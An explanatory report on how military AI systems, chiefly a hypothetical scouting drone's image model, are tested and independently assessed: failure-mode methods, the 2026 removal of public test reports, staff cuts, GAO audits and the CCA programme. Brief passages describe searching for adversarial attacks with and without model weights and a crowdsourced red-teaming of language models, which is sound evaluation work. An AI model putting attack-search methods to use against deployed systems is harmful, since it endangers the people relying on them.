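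| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Unsafe decisions and interactions, including those of people | Which inputs cause the model's errors, and how often |
| Hazard log | The status of each hazard, its mitigation and who accepted it | Shortfalls that nobody regards as a safety matter |
| Deficiency reports | Faults that testers and users noticed | Errors that leave no trace, such as a missed tank |
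| Model and data cards | Intended use, known limits and the origin of the data | Failures that arise outside the model |

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through a system's parts one at a time and list how each could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. Many teams score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. The product can be misleading. Scores of 9, 2 and 2 give 36, as do scores of 3, 4 and 3, although the first failure could kill someone and the second is a nuisance.

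The method suits the drone's radio, which can lose its link, but not its model. When the model misses a tank under a net, no part has broken and every calculation is correct, so a new copy of the model would miss the same tank. Engineers can still list the model's possible wrong outputs, such as a miss, a false alarm or a late report, but they cannot trace each one to a component they could repair.

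System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can identify hazards that arise even when no part has failed. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. For each control action, they ask whether it could cause harm if the controller omits it, takes it at all, takes it at the wrong time or stops it too soon. They then look for what could lead to each harmful case.

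With the drone, one such action is a commander's order to enter a wood, which is unsafe if a tank is there. Analysts might notice that the commander's screen looks the same whether the model has searched the wood and found nothing or cannot see into it. A display that distinguishes "nothing found" from "not searched" would fix this without retraining the model. The second Patriot shootdown was similar, since the officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not realise that they would then fire automatically. But no diagram would reveal that nets in low sun make the model fail, so flight tests are still needed alongside STPA.

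Deficiency reports are biased towards false alarms. A crew sees every false alarm, because it looks at the spot and finds a haystack, but learns of a missed tank only if something else reveals it. Suppose the drone makes 100 errors of each kind, and crews report 60 of the false alarms and 5 of the misses. False alarms would then appear 12 times as common as misses, and the developer might raise the model's cut-off, which would produce more misses.

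Model and data cards are the only instruments in the table designed for learned systems. In the Defense Department's manual, a model card gives the model's measured performance under various relevant conditions and the context in which the model should be used. A data card explains where the data came from, how people collected and annotated it, and which decisions affected the model. One paragraph of the manual requires both cards in every test strategy, but another requires the programme manager to produce such documents "as necessary".

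An average on a card can obscure a failure in specific conditions. A card could accurately report a 6 percent miss rate in low sun without showing the 35 percent miss rate under nets at woodland edges. According to the manual, many systems will probably also contain several models, each with its own training data. Separate cards would not show what happens when the autopilot acts on the image model's false alarms.

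The manual spreads the material for an inventory of failure modes across these cards, a safety strategy for functions that depend on AI, and the working group's records. The group must record issues found in operational testing to guide later tests, and document unexpected or emergent behaviour. Test organisations must also support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. A crew could then go back to the old model if the new one turned out to have a worse failure mode.

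### What a list can hide

A list of known failure modes contains only the failures that somebody has found or imagined. Nobody can fully remove this limitation, but testers can estimate how much the list leaves out.

One way to estimate how many failure modes are missing from a list is to have two teams search separately. Suppose the first finds 20 and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the failure modes on the first team's list, so its 15 are probably about half of all there are, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because failures that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other.

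Another method, from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind from the number of kinds seen only once. If representative flights produce 40 failures, and six of them are of kinds that occurred just once, that chance is about six in 40, or 15 percent. An army with that result should expect failures in service that are not on its list, even if the list is long.

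The length of a list is a poor guide to a system's safety, since a drone with 60 entries may just have been tested more diligently than one with eight. Officials can also mistake a complete list for a safe system, particularly if they have closed most of the entries by writing procedures for crews to follow. If a mission involves ten restrictions and a crew follows each one 99 percent of the time, independently, the crew will break at least one in almost 10 percent of missions. Reviewers should therefore ask how many serious entries are controlled only by a restriction, how much of the operating envelope remains under the restrictions, and whether ordinary crews can remember them.

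Whether to keep the inventory secret is harder to settle, because an enemy who obtained it would know to use nets at woodland edges and move at dusk. The army could classify the exact conditions, but every crew needs them, so many people would know them. An enemy could also discover the weakness by watching which vehicles the drones failed to find. Secrecy would then mainly harm allies and neighbouring units who relied on the drone without knowing its limits. A reasonable compromise is to give users the full entry and publish a vaguer one, such as "performance against camouflaged vehicles falls in some light conditions".

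### The removal of the public test reports

The United States had long published a record of roughly that kind. The test director's annual reports contained unclassified information about weapons' performance and maintenance problems. According to Babel, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Bloomberg report, these reports and the annual assessments by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, were the main public source on major defence programmes. Amy Henninger, the test director, ordered the test director's reports removed from the public website.

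On 30 July 2026 the office took down the links to 25 years of reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Defense Department issues to military personnel and some officials and contractors. They also need the card to see the current list of programmes the director oversees, so outsiders can no longer readily check which weapons are on it.

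The department's reason was that adversaries could use AI and other tools to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities, as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. The concern has some substance, because software can now search 25 years of reports in minutes for details that reveal more together than separately. For example, one report might describe a radar that fails in heat, and another a ship that depends on that radar.

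However, removing the old reports did little to protect them. Foreign governments had had years to copy them. The office had taken down the links but not the files, and on 17 August anyone who knew the addresses could still open many of them. POGO republished the reports and oversight lists it could find on its own site. Withholding future reports would keep more information from both enemies and the public. A defence official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not say whether the department intended to withhold them.

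In a letter of 12 August, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross told the Secretary that all the reports were unclassified and that he should restore them immediately. They cited the law that governs the test director. Under that law, if an annual report is classified or controlled, the director must at the same time give Congress a version that needs no distribution restrictions. That provision concerns what Congress receives. POGO cites a second law, which requires the department to post reports to Congress on a public website, and says the removal appears to violate federal law.

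The letter asked what analysis lay behind the decision and set a 26 August deadline for a reply. It also quoted the GAO's warning that cuts to the test director's office increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Restoring the website would not reveal those shortfalls, because nobody would have recorded them. Winslow Wheeler, a former budget analyst for the Senate and the GAO, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already lost much of their value because readers could no longer tell from them which weapons were succeeding.

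The department has restricted the reports before, pulling them from the website after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Tom Christie, the test director at the time, described the thinking as "why advertise that our weapons don't work", though he favoured putting the reports back, and they later returned. A plan under President Biden to mark the reports as controlled information would also have taken them out of public view, but the department dropped it after public criticism.

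Defense News reported that the card requirement was still in place at the end of August 2026. Congress has since taken up the question in the annual defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July, eight days before the removal, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers on 8 December. In an earlier House text, listed by the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, the title of section 212 mentioned only the test director's deputies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) adds "availability of annual reports" to that title.

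The section will bind the department only if the bill becomes law. DOT&E's latest annual report is dated March 2026, so the next one, on fiscal 2026, will be the first since the removal.

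## Assessment by people other than the developer

The test reports that the department removed from its public website in 2026 were useful because they were third-party assessments, written by people who had neither built the weapons nor run the programmes buying them. The bodies that carry out such assessments differ widely in what they can examine, stop and publish.

| Assessor | What it can examine | What it can block | What it can publish |
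|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test agency | The complete system in the field, the withheld test data, and whatever the contract obtains from the developer | Nothing, though it can report that a system failed | Reports to officials |
| Test director | The department's own records and data, and any operational test | The start of operational testing for a listed programme | An annual report to Congress, with an unclassified version |
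| Institute for Defense Analyses | Data that the department supplies | Nothing | What the department clears |
| Government Accountability Office | Contracts, records and officials' answers | Nothing | Public reports |
| Commercial evaluator | What its contract provides | Nothing | What its contract allows |

### Who can stop a programme

The operational test agency usually sees the most because it runs the trials. It is also the least independent of the five in that it reports to the head of the service that wants the weapon.

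The test director works outside the services. The President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation, under the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The official text, govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, requires the services to report all their operational test results promptly and lets the director send observers to any operational test. It bars the director from developmental testing, except to give advice, so that the office never has to judge its own work.

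Govinfo's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* states that the department may not take a major programme beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until operational testing is complete. This condition does not require the system to pass. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171*, a summary of the same law, adds that a test based only on simulation or document analysis does not count. The programme pays for its own operational tests, which gives its manager a reason to want them short.

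The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) is a nonprofit research centre that supplies the director with analysts and manages the department's raw test data. It has no power over any programme, and the department can end this work by ending a contract, as it did in 2025.

Auditors have more freedom to publish. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can compare what officials did with what their own rules required, though it does not test weapons. Its recommendations are not binding. In December 2025 it made 13 on test policy, such as involving testers earlier. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the department had addressed none of the 13 by the following August.

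The National Academies' 2023 review of Air Force testing was also an outside assessment, but its expert panel examined a whole organisation's methods instead of one weapon. The panel concluded that the Air Force's test processes did not suit AI. It wrote before the department issued its AI manual in 2024 and before the department cut the test director's staff, so the review does not show how well the present rules or workforce perform.

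### What an assessor can conclude without the weights

The director's legal right of access covers records and data "in the Department of Defense". A company's training data may never have been there.

Suppose the army asks an outside laboratory to assess the drone's image model, and the developer offers only an online interface. The laboratory sends pictures and receives the model's reports. With enough labelled pictures of its own, the laboratory can estimate the miss rate in the conditions those pictures show. But it cannot tell whether the model behind the interface is the one the army will receive, because the developer could replace the model at any time.

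If the laboratory has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, it can check whether its file matches the one on the aircraft by comparing their digital fingerprints. It can also run the compressed version of the model on the drone's own computer and keep a copy to compare with later versions.

Access to the model's weights also makes a search for attacks much stronger. A laboratory with only the interface could find out which pixels most affect the model's confidence that a picture shows a tank by changing them one at a time. For a picture of one million pixels, that takes a million queries, or nearly 28 hours at ten a second. With the weights, the laboratory can calculate the effect of small changes to all the pixels at once, using the same mathematics that the developer used in training. Better search methods need far fewer than a million queries through the interface, but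 a laboratory that finds no attack this way still has weaker evidence that none exists than one that searched using the weights.

The laboratory can use the training data to investigate things it can't learn from the weights. If the model misses 8 percent of vehicles in villages, the weights won't show why, but the data might contain 20,000 pictures of farmland and only 200 of villages. The laboratory could then look for other conditions with similarly few pictures. It could also check for leakage between the developer's training and test pictures.

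Assessors need raw test results as well as processed ones. DOT&E (2010) insisted on this in a memo to the services, long before it had to deal with learned systems. Suppose a contractor reports that the drone missed 12 of 300 vehicles, or 4 percent, after leaving out 30 vehicles that the drone passed while the video link was down. If the crew missed all 30, the rate for the complete system is 42 in 330, or 12.7 percent. Leaving them out may be justified, but an assessor who receives only the 4 percent figure cannot judge whether it is.

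An outside assessor needs both the system's files and the data rights, which are the legal permissions to use, copy and share them. A programme office might have the model weights under a licence that forbids it to pass them to another company, so an outside laboratory would never see them. Or the licence might let the laboratory examine all the files but forbid it to publish anything.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) suggests that the government has been slow to learn how to write such contracts. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, four of them at the Defense Department, and found that no agency systematically collected lessons from its purchases, such as which terms on data rights or testing had worked. The Defense Department agreed to change its policy. Thirteen purchases cannot represent the whole government, but the finding concerned the agencies' policies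 as well as individual contracts.

GAO also found that some agencies buy AI as a service, in which the vendor continuously provides outputs. An agency that buys this way may never hold the model's weights. Military users have faced this difficulty too. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent to a later GAO survey complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

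### The MQ-25A tanker

The MQ-25A Stingray is an uncrewed aircraft that the US Navy is buying to refuel other aircraft from its carriers. The dispute over its early testing was about whether the test aircraft was close enough to the one the fleet would receive. That dispute concerned ordinary engineering rather than a trained model, but the same question is just as important for a learned system.

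The 2020 test plan required the Navy to carry out an operational assessment, including the first trials at sea, before deciding whether to start production. The decision was due in fiscal 2023. Production then fell behind. In December 2022 the Navy changed the conditions for that decision and proposed to rely on an early assessment using existing data. The data came from flights between June 2019 and December 2021 by a prototype that Boeing owned, operated and paid for.

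The test director judged this assessment inadequate for a production decision. According to DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System*, the prototype differed from the later design in its internal structure, fuel system, communications and network. Boeing also flew it from a Boeing ground station, while the fleet will use one that includes Lockheed Martin's control system. When the flights took place, the Navy did not intend them to support an operational assessment, and nobody from the director's office observed them.

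The Navy already knew all of these facts. The director, who would not have to answer for the programme's delays, added the judgement that the prototype's flights could not settle how well the production aircraft would perform. The difference in fuel systems alone was serious, because the aircraft's main job is to deliver fuel. The production aircraft may still perform as well as the prototype.

The director's influence had limits. Further delays, rather than the director's objection, kept the Navy from making its production decision in 2023. The first aircraft of the later design arrived in May 2025, and the Navy then planned to decide in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The director again found too little data. In November 2025 the director approved a new master plan but had still not approved any operational test plan, and the Navy intended to decide in fiscal 2026.

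DOT&E's remaining recommendation is that the Navy complete an adequate assessment before the aircraft first becomes operational. Such an assessment traditionally informs the production decision, which comes earlier. The Navy could follow the recommendation exactly and still commit to production first, then learn about a fault on the carrier, when repairs cost more.

An army could face the same choice with its scouting drone. Suppose the developer offers two years of results from its own demonstration aircraft, which carried a better camera and sent video to a large computer on the ground. The results might cover thousands of vehicles, but they would not show how well the compressed model performs on the aircraft the army is buying. An assessor with access to both designs could compare them and ask for trials of the differences that matter, instead of rejecting all the earlier data.

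### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the test director's office cut to 30 civilian posts and 15 assigned military staff. In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the change would return the office to its intended oversight role and place more trust in the military services.

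Hegseth later defended faster buying in general terms. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, as Military Times (2026) reports. The argument has force in wartime. Troops who have no drone might be better off getting one now that misses 8 percent of vehicles than waiting two years for one that misses 5 percent. But officials can only make that trade knowingly if someone has measured the first drone's miss rate.

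The complaint about redundancy is also partly justified, since the service's test agency and the director's staff analyse the same results. But a second analysis can catch faults that the first missed. If two teams working independently each overlook a serious fault in one programme out of five, both will overlook it in only one out of 25. A second team that only reads the first team's summary adds much less.

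GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the audit that Congress requested after the cuts, gives the office's authorised civilian posts by unit:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
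| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher number of civilian posts before the cut, 126, of which 106 were filled. Military Times also gives 126, as does Senator Warren's letter, which cites the audit's briefing slides. At the time of the order, a defence official gave a total of 94 people, 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*.

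The accounts disagree partly because some figures count authorised posts (126 and 89) and others count civilians actually employed (106 and 82). The 37 posts missing from the table probably belonged to units it does not list, since the reorganisation abolished two directorates. The difference between 106 and 82 civilians has no obvious explanation. All the accounts agree that 30 posts remained, so the office lost 76 percent of its civilian posts if it started with 126, or 66 percent if it started with 89.

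It has since recovered some of them, but unevenly. By January 2026, cyber assessment was almost back to its old size, while land warfare had 5 posts, down from 19.

The director's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years in which it had never fallen below 237. (GAO's annual figures show that 173 is the number left after the removals, although Breaking Defense treats it as the number before them.) Staff cuts do not account for the whole drop. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that it no longer needed to watch others.

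Although the list of programmes is shorter, each remaining post covers more of them. The four warfare areas had 62 posts in May 2025, about one for every four programmes on the 2024 list. The number fell to 17 in June, one for every ten programmes on the new list, and rose to 28 by January 2026, one for every six. These ratios are crude, because programmes vary greatly in size and not every post involves assessing weapons.

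Staff who assessed weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. Military Times mentions electronic warfare as one area where expertise had become thin. This lack of expertise is a serious problem for anyone assessing a drone whose boundary monitor depends on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam.

The order also ended contractors' support within seven days. IDA received notice that the department was terminating all of IDA's tasks for the test director, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. Because IDA managed the central store of test data, the director's staff lost access to it for about two months. GAO has since asked whether the department should build its own store. The interruption could be particularly damaging for a learned system, because an assessor needs the results of an earlier version to tell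 whether retraining made the model worse.

### Programmes on the fast track

New AI systems may also escape the director's attention if they go through the *middle tier of acquisition*, a faster route for prototypes and for weapons that the services want to field quickly. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the director's office $10.6 million to oversee more of these efforts. As of February 2026 the office's oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 efforts.

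The services may still have tested the other 95 or so, because they can test a weapon without the director. But the director's staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault as a result. It made no formal recommendation, but asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

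Fewer assessors could also slow down the programmes that the cuts were meant to help, because the director must approve their test plans and a backlog would delay weapons. A former senior defence official raised this risk with DefenseScoop in 2025 and questioned how the smaller office would cope with AI and autonomous systems. The official also pointed out that Hegseth's order did not explain why 30 was the right number or where the $300 million figure came from.

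Congress has since tried to protect the office. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the duties required by law. Legislators also directed the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of a separate spending act. As of May 2026, the office had not reported.

### A survey of ten AI projects

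In October 2026 GAO published a second audit, which dealt directly with AI. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The ten included the armed services, Special Operations Command and several intelligence and defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance processing and tools for tactical decisions.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten respondents had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment. Four said they had requirements that did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, six priorities it set out in 2021. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

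The six who had found risks may be the more reassuring group, because every military system has operational risks and a team that has found none may not have looked hard. The answers about requirements are more troubling, because testers measure a system against its requirements. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes these four answers more strongly than NPR does, as meaning that none of the project's requirements matched the tenets. If so, a tester could confirm that such a project met every requirement without learning, for example, whether users could switch it off.

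The sample of ten projects is very small. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that officials had counted 378 AI projects across the department by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so the sample covers less than 3 percent of them. GAO did not choose the ten at random and warned readers not to generalise from them. Even in a random sample, three answers out of ten would be compatible with anything from 7 to 65 percent of all projects.

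GAO collected the survey answers between June and August 2025, more than a year before it published them, and some of the projects were at an early stage. A team that has not yet built a working prototype may reasonably not know how it will monitor the finished system. If the team still did not know just before fielding, that would be a reason to delay acceptance. The auditors did not run the models, so the survey records what teams said about their plans, not how well the systems worked.

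The audit found firmer evidence about the people meant to help those teams. The council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it had no charter setting how often it should meet. Officials blamed the gap on other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

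The department accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. A project team that ignores them may therefore break no rule, unless its requirements or contract include them.

### Companies and crowds as evaluators

The department has also turned to assessors outside government to test language models, which generate text in response to written prompts. Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, announced in February 2024 that it had won a one-year contract from the department's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), to build a framework for testing the models. The company planned to have people with military experience write prompts and good answers, which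 others would review. Developers would not receive the resulting questions for training.

A company can assemble such a team faster than most government offices, but it may also have an interest in the result. In March 2025 the department chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in military planning. In June 2025 Meta, which develops the Llama language models, bought 49 percent of Scale AI. An evaluator's independence can therefore change after it signs a contract, though neither deal shows that Scale AI scored any model unfairly.

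The older law on operational testing bars a contractor that helped develop a system from helping to set the criteria for evaluating it, according to OpenJurist's *10 USC 2399*, but exempts a company that took part only by testing for the government. A contract for evaluating language models could go further by requiring the evaluator to disclose new owners and customers. The department could also keep the test questions itself and have a second team score a sample of the answers without seeing the first team's scores.

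In January 2025 the CDAO announced the results of a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot in military medicine, run by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on two possible tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical adviser. They reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases.

A crowd is useful because its members notice different problems. A nurse and a surgeon will ask about different things, and both can recognise dangerous medical advice. But 800 reports don't necessarily mean 800 defects, because many people may have found the same one. Like other deliberate searches for failure, the exercise also doesn't produce an error rate. To estimate one, assessors would have to draw a random sample of real notes and have clinicians check the summary of each.

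Most of the participants were the department's own staff, which made them realistic users. The independence came from the group that organised the exercise, but such an assessor still depends on the sponsor for access to the models and for permission to publish the reports in detail.

Since then the department has put more emphasis on speed. Its January 2026 AI strategy calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications and makes "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying them. Evaluators cannot test for objectivity until somebody decides what counts as an objective answer, and that is harder to decide for a question about a disputed border than for one about a drug dose.

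In August 2025 the CDAO moved from the Deputy Secretary's direct supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering. Its understaffed responsible-AI division had to both speed up the adoption of AI and assess it rigorously. Soldier Systems (2026) published the announcement of a Super Intelligence Office, which is to put AI tools in the hands of troops "at speed and scale". If the people who assess a language model work for an office with that task, they have the same conflict of interest as a programme manager with a deadline, and the department needs someone else to check their results.

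## Systems that change after acceptance, and general-purpose language models

Even an independent assessor can judge a system only as it exists on the day of the test, in that day's conditions. If the developer later retrains the drone's image model, the new model will make different mistakes. If the army fits a new camera, the same model will receive different pictures. If the enemy repaints its tanks, the drone's miss rate may rise even though nothing on the drone has changed.

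An army can change how 500 drones behave overnight by sending them one file. Rifles also change after acceptance, as they wear out and go to new climates, but nobody can replace the mechanism of every rifle in a force that quickly.

### Version control and new tests

*Version control* records every change to a system so that testers know which version produced which result. For the drone, each entry would identify the model's parameters, the training data, the compression settings, and the software in the camera and autopilot. The Defense Department's manual on AI requires test plans to track versions of both data and models, and to relate changes in performance to earlier tests. Suppose 300 drones run version 1 and miss 4 percent of vehicles, while 200 run version 2 and miss 9 percent. Without version records, the army would see only the fleet's average of 6 percent, which is not the miss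 rate of either version.

After a change, testers run *regression tests*, which repeat earlier tests to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. With conventional software, they usually expect the same answers as before. A retrained image model may change thousands of answers slightly, so testers have to compare error rates instead. The manual requires as much automation as possible, which is easier with stored pictures than with flights or crew trials.

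Some changes call for a new operational test. The manual makes the programme manager write the criteria that trigger one but does not supply them. For the drone, they might look like this:

| Change | What earlier results still support | What testers should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer map on the crew's screen | The model's miss rate | A short trial with crews |
| A retrained model | The boundary monitor and the radio link | All the stored pictures, then flights in the hardest conditions |
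| A new camera | The boundary monitor | Pictures from that camera, then flights in every condition |
| New enemy camouflage | Results for vehicles without it | Flights against copies of the camouflage |
| A move to another continent | Little about the model | The full operational test, with a new independent dataset |

The triggers should depend on a change's possible effect, not its size. Changing a single number, the model's cut-off, will alter both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

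### An update that improves the average

Suppose the developer retrains the model, and testers run both versions on the same 2,000 vehicles.

| Terrain | Vehicles | Missed by version 1 | Missed by version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 20 (2%) |
| Villages | 600 | 30 (5%) | 24 (4%) |
| Woodland edges | 400 | 28 (7%) | 38 (9.5%) |
| All | 2,000 | 98 (4.9%) | 82 (4.1%) |

Version 2 is better on average and meets the 5 percent limit overall and the 10 percent limit for each terrain. But at woodland edges it misses over a third more vehicles than version 1.

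Testing both versions on the same pictures helps testers judge whether version 2's extra misses are bad luck. Suppose both versions miss the same 24 vehicles at woodland edges, version 1 alone misses another 4, and version 2 alone misses another 14. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3 percent of the time. If each version were tested on different pictures, the same totals of 28 and 38 misses would be much weaker evidence of a difference, because luck would produce a gap at least that large about 20 percent of the time.

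Which version is better depends on where a unit fights. If a unit meets vehicles only on farmland and at woodland edges, version 1 misses fewer when more than 44 percent of them are at woodland edges, and an enemy can choose to put them there. The army therefore needs a separate criterion for updates. For example, it could require that performance not get clearly worse in any important condition, even if it stays within the limit for that condition. The army could then refuse version 2, or keep version 1 for units near forests and pay to support both.

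Such a rule can also block good updates. If testers check 20 conditions, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an update that is no worse anywhere would fail at least one check 64 percent of the time, assuming the checks are independent. Testers should reserve the rule for the conditions that matter most or require stronger evidence of a decline in each condition before rejecting an update.

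Crews who learned to rely on version 1 at woodland edges will rely on version 2 there too unless someone warns them. Each update therefore needs its own entries in the failure-mode inventory.

### Detecting drift and going back

*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs or the system that makes earlier test results less applicable. The manual requires test organisations to make sure drift can be detected in a timely way. A rising miss rate would be the clearest sign, but crews seldom learn of the tanks they missed, so annotators have to check the video to measure it. If one frame in 100 contains a vehicle, they have to check 20,000 frames to find about 200 vehicles, which takes nearly 28 hours at five seconds a frame.

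A less laborious method is to monitor the inputs, for example the brightness and colour of the pictures, or the spread of the model's confidence scores. This produces many false alarms. If software checks 20 independent properties each day, and each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, crews would get at least one on about 66 days a year. An alarm is a reason to have annotators check a sample, not to ground the fleet. The method can also miss the drift that matters most, since a good camouflage net makes a picture look like ordinary woodland.

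If an update performs badly, the army can return to the previous version, which the manual requires test organisations to support. The old model still has to work with the current camera and autopilot, so testers should rehearse the return before they accept the update. Going back also restores old weaknesses. If the army updated the model to detect vehicles under new camouflage, the previous version will miss them again.

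### One decision or several

In *staged acceptance*, officials permit a narrow use first and widen it as evidence grows. An army that makes a single acceptance decision instead fields the whole fleet for every intended use at once.

The main benefit of fielding only a few drones at first is that a hidden defect does less harm. Suppose a defect causes one serious failure in 500 missions, each drone flies once a day, and the army needs three weeks after the first failure to find the cause. With 500 drones in service, about 21 more failures would occur in that time. With 20 drones, fewer than one would, on average. The drawback is that 20 drones take 25 days to fly the 500 missions that the full fleet flies in one day.

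A good record in one stage does not justify every wider use. A thousand successful missions over farmland are weak evidence of how a system will perform at woodland edges, so testers need results from the conditions that the next stage would add. Retraining between stages may also invalidate part of the record. The stages protect nobody if officials cannot refuse to continue, and refusing becomes expensive once they have signed production contracts.

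### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets intended to accompany crewed fighters and carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with little direction from the pilots. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded the first production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The companies are to build at least 150 aircraft between them by the end of the decade, and the Air Force eventually wants about 1,000.

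The General Atomics prototype, the YFQ-42A, had first flown only ten months earlier. Anduril's YFQ-44A had also gone through ground tests and begun flight testing. In spring 2026 the Experimental Operations Unit, part of the Air Force's combat command, flew the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base with help from a test wing. According to Chomsky's *U.S. Air Force advances Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, operators, not engineers or test pilots, prepared and controlled the aircraft on every flight. A few maintainers with limited training readied it for repeated flights, which is useful evidence of suitability. But the exercise was an experiment to refine tactics and procedures, not an operational test of whether the aircraft could carry out its combat missions.

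On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the software, reviewed the accident with the Air Force and resumed flights in May. Its announcement does not describe the autopilot as a learned system or list the earlier tests that engineers repeated on the corrected version. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, told reporters that the crash did not influence the decision to buy from both companies.

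The Air Force buys the software that flies the missions separately from the aircraft, and it has yet to choose the main software. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes a pool of six suppliers. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, won funding for the first of two six-month competitive phases. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027, so it committed to building the aircraft about a year before it will know whose software will usually control them.

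A government-owned technical standard is meant to let any supplier's software run on either aircraft. This makes bad software easier to replace, but three programs on two aircraft make six combinations to test, and programs that meet the same standard can still behave differently. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, which gives suppliers a reason to listen to crews.

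Testing continued after the contracts. In October an F-22 pilot gave an Anduril aircraft high-level instructions in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). In November several CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practised attacking aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The aircraft used Shield AI's software, so testers will need to repeat these tests if the Air Force chooses another supplier.

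*YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a YFQ-42A has also fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target. The test could therefore show that the aircraft releases the missile properly, but not that it can destroy a real opponent.

### The December 2025 audit

Systems that change repeatedly need repeated tests, but GAO found in a December 2025 audit that most of the department's test policies do not require them. GAO compared those policies with the practices of leading companies, which test a basic version early, get users' reactions and improve it in cycles.

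The department requires iterative test plans for programmes on its software acquisition route. On the routes for major weapons and for rapid prototyping and fielding, which account for most spending on weapons, it requires them only for cybersecurity testing. None of the programmes whose documents GAO reviewed planned to use a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the system, for iterative testing. Officials at nearly half of the programmes had not asked testers for advice when they wrote the acquisition strategy. Some Air Force testers then waited an extra year while the service negotiated with a contractor for data and models.

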